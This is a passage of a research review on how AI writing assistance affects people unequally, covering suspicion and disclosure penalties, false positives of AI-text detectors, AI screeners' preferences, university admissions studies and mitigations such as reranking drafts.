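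A stronger reason for caution is that suspicion of White men varied across the three experiments, even though all three used the same two names for them, Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer. Readers suspected White men 42.2% of the time when the other profiles showed White women, 40.2% when they showed Black men and 35.1% when they showed East Asian men. That range is as wide as the gaps between groups. Readers may have compared the profiles, so that a White man seemed more likely to have used AI next to a White woman than next to an East Asian man. The samples may also have differed. Either way, the percentages aren't stable estimates of how often people suspect each group.

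They are also probably higher than they would be in everyday life, because the researchers told participants that the freelancers might have used AI. The University of Michigan describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans in which most people who got no such hint didn't consider that a personal message might come from AI.

### Why an equal penalty can have an unequal effect

Readers were much less willing to hire the writer when they suspected AI. They rated their willingness to hire between 70 and 80 on average when they thought a person had written the text, and about 40 when they were sure that AI had. Neither this drop nor the drop in judged quality differed significantly by gender, race or nationality.

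It would be easy to conclude that no group lost more than another in hiring. But Kadoma and colleagues compared women and men whom readers suspected equally, and a comparison of this kind leaves out any harm that comes from readers suspecting one group more often. If readers suspect a share *s* of a group's texts and suspicion lowers the hiring rating by *D* points, the group's average loss is

$$L_g = s_g D$$

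and the difference between two groups is

$$L_A - L_B = D\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The difference is zero only if readers suspect both groups equally often or don't penalise the writers they suspect. With a drop of 35 points and the gender gap of 6.9 percentage points, men lose about 2.4 points more than women. This estimate is probably too high, because 35 points separates the most and least suspicious readers, while *s* also includes readers who only thought AI use probable.

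A gap of 2.4 points is small, but it would matter more if an employer rejected everyone they suspected of using AI. Then 57.8% of the men and 64.7% of the women would remain in consideration, which makes a woman's chance 12% better than a man's.

Both calculations assume that suspicion causes the drop, but some readers may suspect AI because they already dislike the text. The researchers randomly assigned the writing style but couldn't assign suspicion.

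The group that loses in these experiments isn't always a disadvantaged one. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, propose that readers are most suspicious of people whose ability others already doubt, because they see these people's AI use as a cover for incompetence and everyone else's as normal. The paper cites a 2024 report on teenagers as evidence that teachers' false accusations of AI plagiarism are over twice as common against Black students as against white ones. The freelance experiment found no racial gap, but both results can be right. A teacher who knows a student's earlier marks may find a good essay surprising, whereas the participants knew only each freelancer's name, face and one press release, and the researchers chose names that suggest high social status for both races.

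### When readers know about the AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of disclosing AI use by telling randomly chosen readers that the writer used AI. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a human-written news article about health. The 1,970 participants saw an author who was Asian, Black or White, and a man, a woman or non-binary. For half of the combinations, a note said that the article "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools".

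The note about AI lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .021), and the penalty didn't differ significantly by the author's race or gender. This is weak evidence that the penalty was equal across these groups. The average penalty was only about 2.3 times its standard error, and the standard error for comparing the penalties for any two of the three races or three genders is almost two and a half times as large. If the penalties for women and men differed by as much as the average penalty, an experiment of this size would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the difference. About a fifth of participants also misremembered whether there was a note about AI, which would make any penalty look smaller.

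Cheong and colleagues also had two language models rate the article. Both gave it lower ratings when it carried the note mentioning AI. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points above Asian authors, and Qwen2.5-7B rated women 0.133 points above men. With the note, these gaps mostly disappeared, because GPT-4o-mini lowered its ratings more for Black authors than for Asian authors, and Qwen lowered its ratings more for women than for men.

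A British survey seems to show a much harsher penalty for women. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Zehra Chatoo, a think tank founder, showed 1,000 adults the same AI-made résumé under the name Emily Clarke or James Clarke. Readers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One reader wrote that she "can't even write a CV herself", while another thought James had just needed a bit of help.

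But by Chatoo's own account, every participant learned that the candidate had used AI. Measuring whether AI use hurt Emily more than James also required two more groups of readers, one rating Emily and one rating James, who heard nothing about AI. If readers would have trusted Emily less anyway, the survey found ordinary prejudice against women and no additional AI penalty. The comments suggest that some readers did hold the AI use against her in particular, but a few comments can't show how common that was.

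The clearest result for women comes from a study of computer code, not prose. Gai and colleagues showed more than 1,000 engineers the same Python code, told some of them that the author had used AI, and asked them all to rate the author. According to LeadDev, the engineers rated AI users 6% less competent if they were men and 13% less competent if they were women. When men who didn't use AI judged women, the penalty was 26%.

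A later experiment on code found no penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each. Labelling code as written with AI had a negligible effect on the author's rated competence (*d* = −0.07), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. Of the participants, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves. In the earlier experiment, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI (*d* = −0.46, against −0.02 for those who had).

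The Microsoft result may be partly due to engineers overlooking the label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The researchers didn't check who had noticed it. They also kept the author's gender ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether the extra penalty for women disappears as well. The same engineers still showed prejudice about seniority, rating code as worse when its supposed author was junior.

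Readers of prose differ in similar ways. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues had 786 people rate essays and stories, and told about half of them how the author had used ChatGPT. Disclosure lowered ratings most clearly when ChatGPT had written the draft, and readers who were confident in their own writing lowered their ratings more. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people persistently devalue AI-generated creative writing. But when machine-learning experts judged research abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosure raised their ratings of every kind of abstract. Experts who had to guess the author focused on looking for words such as "delve".

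The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the reader and the text. This could affect groups unequally even if no reader cared about the author's identity. For example, if older people or migrants more often apply to employers who dislike AI, they will be penalised more for the same use.

### What detectors mistake for AI

Some institutions use software to decide whom to suspect. A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels as AI-generated, and a group with more false positives faces more false accusations.

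The best-known evidence of such a difference is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), while the detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers. The likely reason is that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict:

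$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives each of the *n* words, based on the words before it. AI text tends to have low perplexity because a model builds it from words it finds probable. People with a smaller English vocabulary also tend to choose common, predictable words, so a detector that looks for low perplexity will confuse their writing with AI text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that only texts under 300 words showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers. The paper raises the same worry about autistic writers, though the evidence for them is so far anecdotal.

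The TOEFL study compared different people writing about different things, so language wasn't the only possible cause. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. It used 135,389 English texts by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and university applications. Native speakers had edited them for Wordvice, a company that employs one of the researchers, and could use AI only to catch mechanical errors. Most of the texts date from 2018 to 2022, so AI wrote practically none of those. The table gives the false positives on texts from those years for eight of the 13 detectors.

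| Detector | False positives, original text | False positives, edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A native English-speaking editor's corrections more than halved false positives for MAGE but raised them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. If detectors in general mistook non-native English for AI, the corrections should have lowered false positives for all of them. Heavier editing also tended to change the detectors' scores more. Paying for an editor may therefore make a researcher more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector a journal uses.

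The extreme rates result more from how the test was set up than from the detectors themselves. Park and colleagues converted all the detectors' scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and labelled everything above 0.5 as AI. If a detector flagged every text at that cutoff, a sensible user would set a different one. The direction of each change is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. But the study included only texts that native speakers had corrected, and none that they had written, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers.

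Other audits do compare groups, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems and found that they more often labelled essays by learners of English as AI, so the bias seen in 2023 hasn't disappeared. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that open detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for AI, and that only one commercial detector still worked when false positives were capped at 0.5%.

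Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, cover far more groups. They collected over 200,000 texts that vary by age, dialect, political leaning and four other characteristics, and made AI versions that imitate each group's style. Four open detectors often had low recall for underrepresented groups. Members of a group face false accusations if detectors fail to recognise its human texts as human, but they can use AI with less risk of discovery if detectors miss the AI versions. An audit should therefore report the two kinds of error separately for every group.

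Commercial detectors are now much less likely to flag human-written text as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. It also finds that AI-written essays were penalized in real admissions decisions, but that international applicants faced no more false positives than other applicants.

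These detectors can still harm non-native speakers, even if they rarely flag purely human text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of published abstracts after light editing with AI, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Such a flag is accurate if the rules forbid all AI, but it is a false accusation if they allow help with language.

People who write in a second language have more reason to ask AI to edit their work. By the earlier estimate, 72% of biomedical papers from non-English-speaking countries and 37% from English-speaking ones had AI help. If all of this help were light editing and a detector flagged 64% of it, the detector would flag 46% of the first set of papers and 24% of the second, even if it never flagged a purely human text. As with the freelancers, one group would face more suspicion even though each text was treated equally.

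Detectors are also easy to evade. When the same researchers "humanized" AI text, rewriting it to hide its origin, more than 96% of it got past both Pangram and GPTZero. Someone who deliberately disguises AI text can therefore escape detection more easily than an honest author who used a chatbot to correct some grammar.

### When the reader is an AI

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applications, and they may score AI-written text higher. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write a cover letter for each of 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because every model wrote for every candidate, differences in the candidates' ability can't explain higher scores for one model's letters.

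When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above their own average and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, with the largest advantage falling to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference.

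Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. The researchers simulated a contest in which the 25 stronger candidates all used Llama and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. When everybody used the same model, the letters pushed roughly two of the stronger candidates out of the top half. The difference between the models pushed out about 1.8 more. This was the worst of all the pairings, and real applicants wouldn't divide so neatly.

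The evaluators mostly rewarded visible features of the text. The most important was how closely a letter resembled the job advertisement. The second, much less important, was how easy the letter was to read. These features accounted for nearly all the differences between models, so an applicant using a less favoured model could probably catch up by asking it to follow the advertisement more closely.

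Pagan and colleagues argue that the preference hurts poorer applicants, who can't pay for the best models and have to run a small one on their own computer. That seems doubtful, because people with little money are more likely to use the free version of a chatbot than to install a model themselves. The study had no data on which applicants use which model, and price doesn't reliably predict success either. With the letters alone, the old and cheap GPT-4o-mini did almost as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evaluators saw the same gender-neutral name throughout, so the experiment can't show whether women or men gain more.

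A larger disadvantage probably falls on people who don't use AI at all. In work by Xu and colleagues, AI evaluators preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human ones 67 to 82% of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. Older people and those with less education use AI least, so an AI evaluator with this preference would tend to disadvantage them even if it had no information about their age or schooling.

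*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers rate a paper differently when its authors disclose using AI. The study took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, produced 23,652 reviews. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that AI had polished the writing, but all six did when it said that AI had written the entire paper. Scientists who use AI only for help with English therefore seem able to disclose it to these reviewers without getting lower ratings, unlike with the older models that rated the news article.

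Applicants who let AI write everything and don't mention it benefit from both kinds of preference. Dupree and Liang cite a survey of over 48,000 employees in which 57% hid their use of AI. They expect workers from marginalised groups to document their use more often, or to have to, because others already question their ability. If so, these workers will be penalised for disclosure more often, even when evaluators treat all disclosures alike.

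## Following the effects through to a decision on university admission

University applicants, like employees, may want to hide their use of AI because the rules may forbid it. Researchers can still follow AI's effects further in admissions than in most hiring, because universities keep the essays, grades and decisions. Essays from before ChatGPT also show how people wrote without it.

Three studies of American institutions found different results. At a master's programme, AI-written essays were linked to a lower chance of admission. At an engineering school, this link was stronger for poorer applicants. At a medical school, the study found no link.

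### A ban that most applicants ignored

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel analysed 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote at least five short essays, and from 2023 they had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Even so, the detector GPTZero classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025.

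In 2025 the share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. Language probably explains only part of this difference, because the gap between applicants who had to submit an English test score and those who didn't was smaller. Applicants with low and high scores on the verbal part of the entrance exam used AI about equally, so it was not mainly an aid for weak applicants.

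To measure quality, the researchers had a language model score every essay on seven aspects, such as grammar and commitment to public service. They weighted the aspects to match the ratings of five admissions officers, and the combined score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. Grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release. By 2025 the improvement was about twice as large among international applicants as among domestic ones, even after the researchers allowed for changes in who applied. The essays' substance improved less, and some of that improvement began before ChatGPT.

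International applicants were 1.8 times as likely to submit an AI-written essay, and that difference could account for most of the doubling. The improvement is an average over everyone in the group, including people who wrote alone, so the doubling doesn't show that AI helped each international user more.

### Estimating the penalty

In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. But AI users differed from other applicants in many ways, so Isley and colleagues tried to compare applicants with similar files. They turned grades, test scores, work history and recommendation letters into about 400 measures and used a method called double machine learning.

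The method uses two predictions for each applicant, both from models trained on other applicants. One is the number of AI-written essays that somebody with this file would typically submit. The other is the chance that the programme would admit somebody with this file. The researchers then checked whether people who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted also got in less often than predicted:

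$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D_i)(Y_i - \hat Y_i)}{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D_i)^2}$$

Here *D* is the number of AI-written essays, *Y* is 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection, and hats mark predictions. Suppose the predictions from an applicant's file are one AI-written essay and a 20% chance of an offer, but the applicant submits three and is rejected. The actual values differ from the predictions by +2 and −0.2, and many such cases would produce a negative estimate.

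The estimated penalty was 1.5 points per AI-written essay, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7. AI users submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so a typical user lost about 3.5 points.

When the researchers also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or 6.0 for a typical user. This may seem odd, since adjusting for more things usually shrinks an estimate. But AI has two opposite effects here. It improves the writing, which helps the applicant, and it makes the essay look AI-written, which hurts. The two estimates fit together if

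$$-1.5 = -2.6 + 1.1$$

so that better writing wins back 1.1 of the 2.6 points. An applicant who uses AI gets both effects, which makes 1.5 the better guide to what AI does to their chances. The higher figure compares an AI-written essay with an equally good human one. It may exaggerate the penalty, because someone who reached that quality alone may be a stronger candidate in other ways than someone who needed AI to reach it.

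Both figures could still reflect something other than AI use. The adjustment removed about four-fifths of the original 7.7 points, so AI users clearly had weaker applications on average, and any weakness that the 400 measures missed could explain some or all of the rest. The officers saw only the file, so the missing factor would have to be visible there. For example, people who are half-hearted about public policy may rely more on AI and also give vaguer reasons for applying, and an automated score might miss the vagueness.

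Results were similar with another detector, Pangram, and with looser definitions of AI use, so GPTZero's mistakes are unlikely to have produced the penalty. But these checks can't rule out this kind of confounding.

### Officers who suspect the wrong essays

The admissions office didn't use detection software, so any penalty for using AI itself must have come from readers who noticed it. To test whether officers could spot AI writing, Isley and colleagues asked the five officers to judge up to 100 past essays each, half of them AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, an officer would be more suspicious of the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

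Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI. Among essays of the same measured quality, each step from "very likely human" toward "very likely AI" on a six-point scale went with a quality rating about 0.12 points lower, also on a six-point scale. Actual AI authorship made no detectable difference to the ratings. As with the fictional freelancers, some officers may have suspected an essay because they disliked it. But the pattern suggests that applicants get lower ratings for looking like AI users, whether or not they used AI.

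Suspicion of AI use probably also hurt some honest applicants. The reported figures imply that officers leaned towards "AI" for about 71% of AI-written essays and 33% of human ones. In 2024, only 22% of the submitted essays were mainly AI-written. If officers suspected those submitted essays at the same rates, about 62% of the essays they suspected would have been human. Many of these suspicions would be mild, and ratings dropped most steeply when officers thought an essay was very likely AI-written. Still, the main analysis counts wrongly suspected applicants in the group without AI, so comparing the two groups understates how much suspicion hurts applicants.

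The researchers don't report the penalty separately for international and domestic applicants, or for women and men. Even if every AI user lost the same 3.5 points, international applicants would lose an average of 2.4 points and domestic applicants 1.3, given the rates of use in 2025. This is only an illustration, because the programme overhauled its admissions process in 2025 after seeing the early results, and the researchers didn't analyse that year's decisions.

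The study was also too small to compare groups well. Even with two groups of equal size, it would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between their penalties, which is as large as the average penalty.

### Fee waivers and the odds of admission

In a much larger study, *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) did compare groups, using 81,663 applications to a selective engineering school from the 2020 to 2024 admission cycles. They counted applicants as poorer if their application fee was waived because of financial need, and as better off otherwise.

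Their detector estimates how much of an essay came from AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing its words with those in essays from before ChatGPT and essays by GPT-4o. In the 2024 cycle, the average score was 0.102 for poorer applicants and 0.080 for better-off applicants. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI, so the two groups were about equally likely to use it. But poorer applicants were more likely to use it heavily, with 22.7% scoring above 0.13, compared with 18.7% of better-off applicants.

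The researchers then estimated how admission varied with the score among applicants with similar grades, test scores, schools and other characteristics. Their model gives a coefficient β for each group, and the fall in the odds of admission at an AI score of α is

$$1 - e^{\beta\alpha}$$

The coefficients are −0.922 for better-off applicants and −1.949 for poorer ones. A score of 1 means a wholly AI-written essay, which gives falls of 60% and 86%. Those are the headline figures, but few essays came close to 1. Among essays with any sign of AI, the median score was 0.092. At a score of 0.1, the calculation is

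$$1 - e^{-0.0922} = 0.09, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.1949} = 0.18$$

so the odds fall by 9% and 18%.

The table also converts these falls into percentage points, using the school's 2024 rates as the baseline. That year, the school admitted or waitlisted 26.3% of better-off applicants and 12.3% of poorer ones.

| AI score | Fall in odds, better-off | Fall in odds, poorer | Fall in chance, better-off | Fall in chance, poorer |
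|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 18% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 17% | 32% | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 13.9 points | 10.3 points |

At realistic scores, the two groups lose almost the same number of percentage points in their chance of admission. Poorer applicants lose twice as much from using AI only when the loss is measured in odds.

Even on that scale, the evidence for a difference is modest. It is statistically significant in the main model (*p* = .023), but at a score of 0.1, the interval for the extra fall among poorer applicants runs from 1% to 17%. Lee and colleagues also estimated a separate model for each group, which gave falls of 62% and 83% for a wholly AI-written essay. The difference between the two models' coefficients has a *p*-value of about .07.

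Another doubt is that part of the score seems to measure prose that merely resembles a chatbot's. Essays already averaged between 0.03 and 0.05 before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have used AI. Readers may have disliked such prose long before chatbots existed. One way to check is to test whether the score also predicted rejection in those earlier years. If it did, some of the apparent AI penalty would be a penalty for formulaic writing.

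### A gap that widened too early

Before the 2024 cycle, the school admitted or waitlisted 23.6% of better-off applicants and 12.9% of poorer ones, a gap of 10.7 points. The gap grew to 14.0 points in 2024. Lee and colleagues argue that heavier AI use and a steeper penalty together help explain the increase.

The researchers' year-by-year analysis makes it unlikely that AI widened the gap. After adjustment for grades and other characteristics, the gap barely changed (*p* = .95) between the 2023 and 2024 cycles, when AI use rose sharply. It had widened a year earlier, between 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the 2023 deadline. The researchers suggest that the gap widened because pandemic policies that let applicants leave out test scores ended, and they accept that the figures don't show an effect of AI on the gap.

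This removes what looked like independent support for the steeper penalty, though it doesn't refute that finding, which comes from comparing applicants within 2024. If AI hurt poorer applicants substantially more, the gap should have grown when they started using it, unless something else helped them at the same time.

The researchers also tested whether differences in style could explain the steeper penalty. Poorer applicants with signs of AI use wrote slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary, but adjusting for 11 such measures reduced the difference between the groups by only 7.1%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that readers judge AI use differently depending on the applicant. That may be so, but such measures describe an essay only crudely. For example, poorer applicants might have used AI in ways that made their stories less specific, and readers could have marked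 those stories down regardless of the applicant's income.

### The medical school without a penalty

*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) compared 3,000 essays from the 2021–2022 application cycle with 3,000 from 2023–2024, using GPTZero to estimate the probability that a person had written the whole essay. Among main personal statements, this probability was below one half for 2.7% in the earlier cycle and 12.3% in the later one.

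The researchers tested whether the probability predicted an interview or an offer among 815 applicants in the later cycle, after adjusting for grades, test scores and background. Neither link was statistically significant. They concluded that AI brought no advantage or disadvantage in admissions.

The data can't support such a firm conclusion. An essay that was certainly not wholly human was associated with 38% lower odds of an interview than one that certainly was, with a 95% interval from 67% lower to 15% higher. The odds of an offer were an estimated 12% lower, with an interval from 66% lower to more than twice as high. An applicant with a 10% chance of an offer could therefore have anything from about a 4% to a 19% chance instead. That range easily includes a penalty as large as the one at the policy programme.

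The reason is that few applicants were both likely AI users and successful. About 100 of the 815 would have had a probability below one half, and at the overall acceptance rate about ten of those would have received an offer. The school made only 79 offers in all, far too few to test whether any penalty differed between groups.

| | Policy master's | Engineering school | Medical school |
|---|---|---|---|
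| Measure of AI use | Number of essays classed as AI-written | Estimated share of AI text in one essay | Probability that one essay was wholly human |
| Applicants in the outcome analysis | Everyone in 2023 and 2024 | 17,654 | 815 |
| Outcome | Offer | Offer or waiting list | Interview; offer |
| Result | 1.5 points lower per AI-written essay | Lower odds, especially for poorer applicants | No significant link |
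| Who used AI more | International and younger applicants | Poorer applicants | Younger applicants and those who needed a visa |

The two analyses measured AI use differently. At the policy programme, a reader could come to suspect AI use from at least five essays, and the analysis counted all of the AI-written ones. The medical school analysis used only the personal statement, which showed fewer signs of AI than the school's additional essays, so some applicants in its "human" group may have used AI heavily in their other essays. The detector's probability is also a noisy measure of use, because a value of 0.6 means that the detector is unsure, not that AI wrote 40% of the essay. Noise of this kind tends to hide a real effect.

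The two schools' applicants also differed. Those at the medical school were unusually strong academically, and the school seems to have looked favourably on disadvantaged ones. Applicants whose parents had neither a degree nor a professional or managerial job had more than three times the odds of an offer compared with others who had similar scores. They showed no more signs of AI use than the rest. At the engineering school, poorer applicants used AI more and had lower odds of admission even without it. Findings about class from one school may not apply to the other.

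The schools' formal rules on AI were similar, which limits how much they can explain about differences between the schools. The national service that handles medical school applications banned AI-written essays in the 2023–2024 cycle, much as the policy programme did. The engineering school's applicants used the Common App, a shared application system that treats AI-generated content as fraud, according to *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026). Schools can still differ in how much weight readers give to essays and how much AI use bothers those readers, but none of the studies measured this across schools.

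Together, the studies make a small average penalty plausible in places that ban AI. The evidence that the penalty is larger for poorer applicants comes from one school and one detector. Nobody has yet tested whether it is larger for international applicants or for women.

### Whose essays AI imitates

AI would presumably help poorer applicants if it made their essays sound like those of richer applicants. In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whose essays AI writing resembles. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write more than 25,000 essays on real application questions, without telling the models anything about an applicant's background. They compared these with essays by 35,789 Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 applicants to an engineering programme at a private university. The applicants all wrote their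 essays before ChatGPT was released.

Alvero and colleagues counted 76 features of style, such as verbs and long words, and picked out those that differed most between groups of applicants. The AI essays were closer to men's than to women's on 66 to 79% of the 29 features that separated the two, depending on the model and the set of applicants. They were closer to essays by applicants with a college-educated parent on 76 to 81% of the 37 features linked to parents' education. They also tended to be closer to essays by applicants from areas with more friendships between richer and poorer people. The researchers concluded that AI writes most like men with more social privilege.

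The claim about men is less certain than the claim about privilege. The researchers matched each AI essay to the closest human essay using all 76 features together, with the following results.

| | Women, all applicants | Women, closest to GPT-3.5 | Women, closest to GPT-4 | No parent with a degree, all applicants | No parent with a degree, closest to GPT-3.5 | No parent with a degree, closest to GPT-4 |
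|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 62% | 72% | 45% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Private university | 34% | 32% | 30% | 20% | 4% | 7% |

At the University of California, the authors whose writing was closest to GPT-3.5's were more likely to be women than applicants overall, while those closest to GPT-4's were less likely. At the private university, there was little difference by gender, but almost none of the closest authors lacked a college-educated parent. The pattern for parents' education was very weak at the University of California.

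The percentages may also depend on fewer people than the sample sizes suggest, because AI essays varied so little in style that a few human essays could be the closest match for many of them. Even the closest match could be very different from the AI essay, since AI essays generally differed more from everyone's writing than the groups of applicants differed from one another. Alvero and colleagues point out that the models don't write like any particular group.

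This distance may help explain why a privileged style doesn't necessarily improve an applicant's chances of admission. An essay can use the long words typical of applicants whose parents have degrees but lack the details that make a story convincing. Readers also see the rest of the file, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a very polished essay may look suspicious when it comes from a poorer applicant. The same polish would be unsurprising from an applicant at an expensive private school. Researchers could test this explanation by attaching the same AI-assisted essay to files that differ only in the applicant's background and asking admissions officers to rate them.

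Poorer applicants may also get less help with using AI discreetly or finding out whether they are allowed to use it. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants who are the first in their families to go to college, reports that they often learn to use AI on their own, and that one sent in drafts that sounded as if Claude had written them. This is one teacher's experience, but Anderson also cites a College Board study of more than 10,000 students, parents and teachers, in which private schools were more than twice as likely as public ones to both allow generative AI and have a policy on it.

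Such guidance matters more as the rules diverge. The medical application service now allows AI if the final essay truly reflects the applicant's own work and experiences. The University of Pennsylvania doesn't prohibit AI but asks applicants to retain ownership of their work, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Admissions releases AI guidelines for undergraduate application cycle* (2026). Other colleges allow proofreading tools or encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas. Applicants who follow one college's advice may break another's rules, but if they avoid AI everywhere, they give up help that some colleges accept.

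## Reducing unequal effects

Clearer rules are one way to reduce unequal effects. Developers can also change the assistant, writers can change how they use it, and employers and universities can change what they ask applicants for. Most tests of these measures report only average effects, so it is often unclear whether a measure helps the groups that need it.

### Warnings and instructions

The easiest change a developer can make is to add a warning. Röttger and colleagues tested several with 669 new writers, who followed the same steps as in the main British study. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they edited the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own. Depending on the version, the message mentioned changes that earlier writers had disliked (such as seeming more extreme), changes they had welcomed (such as clearer prose), or both. Without a message,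 people edited the AI paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. No version of the message significantly affected either rate.

The researchers concluded that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept text that misrepresents them. But writers can't learn from a general warning how the AI changed their own paragraph. A specific message, such as "readers will probably place you at 82, and you said 65", might work better, but the study didn't test one. With roughly 170 writers in each condition and three paragraphs per writer, the study could also easily have missed a change in preference of less than about nine percentage points.

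Developers can also instruct the model not to distort the writer's position. In a further experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the prompt that gave this instruction, described the shift towards extremity and explained that most writers dislike it. The AI still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the added text, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .08). Both figures are higher than in the main study because the models worked only from bullet points.

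### Choosing among several drafts

Reranking worked better. In this method, the assistant writes several drafts and a program selects one. Röttger and colleagues first trained two reward models, which are models that learn to predict a rating. One learned from 6,756 paragraphs to predict where readers would place a paragraph's position on an issue, from 0 to 100. The other learned from 3,378 sets of bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer had composed alone. For each new writer, the system then took these steps:

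1. The assistant wrote ten drafts from the writer's bullet points.
2. The paragraph model predicted the position *s* that readers would see in each draft.
3. The bullet-point model predicted the position *t* that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph.
4. The program calculated how much more extreme each draft would seem than the writer's own paragraph:

$$\delta = |s - 50| - |t - 50|$$

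5. It multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the draft was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme. The writer received the draft with the smallest result.

Suppose the bullet points suggest a position of 70, and three of the drafts would come across as 85, 74 and 65. Their weighted errors are 10.3, 2.8 and 2.2. The writer gets the draft at 65, although the one at 74 is slightly closer to 70.

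Reranking reduced the shift towards extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, a fall of 54.6%. But writers also preferred the AI paragraph to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Writers probably liked these drafts less because reranking also removed changes they wanted. AI's boost to apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, its boost to clarity by 26.9% and its boost to apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Readers' judgments of these qualities are linked to how extreme a text seems. Someone who writes that vaccination must be compulsory sounds more extreme, but also clearer and more confident, than someone who would, on balance, require it for care workers. A program that picks the less extreme draft will therefore tend to pick the less confident one. The more closely readers' ratings of a quality were linked to extremity, the more reranking reduced AI's effect on it (*r* = 0.72).

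The researchers fear that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants if users like them less. That seems right, though some of the lost confidence was no real loss, because the extra confidence was also a distortion for a writer who was unsure.

The study doesn't report whether reranking helped some groups more than others, but its rule could treat political sides unequally. The rule allows errors towards the middle to be about one and a half times as large as errors towards the extremes. If an assistant makes supporters of a policy sound firmer and opponents sound milder, the rule will correct the opponents' texts less. It also uses only the distance from 50, so a draft at 30 counts as a perfect match for a writer at 70. A developer worried about assistants that reverse right-leaning opinions more often than left-leaning ones would do better to minimise |*s*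 − *t*|, the distance between the writer's position and the draft's.

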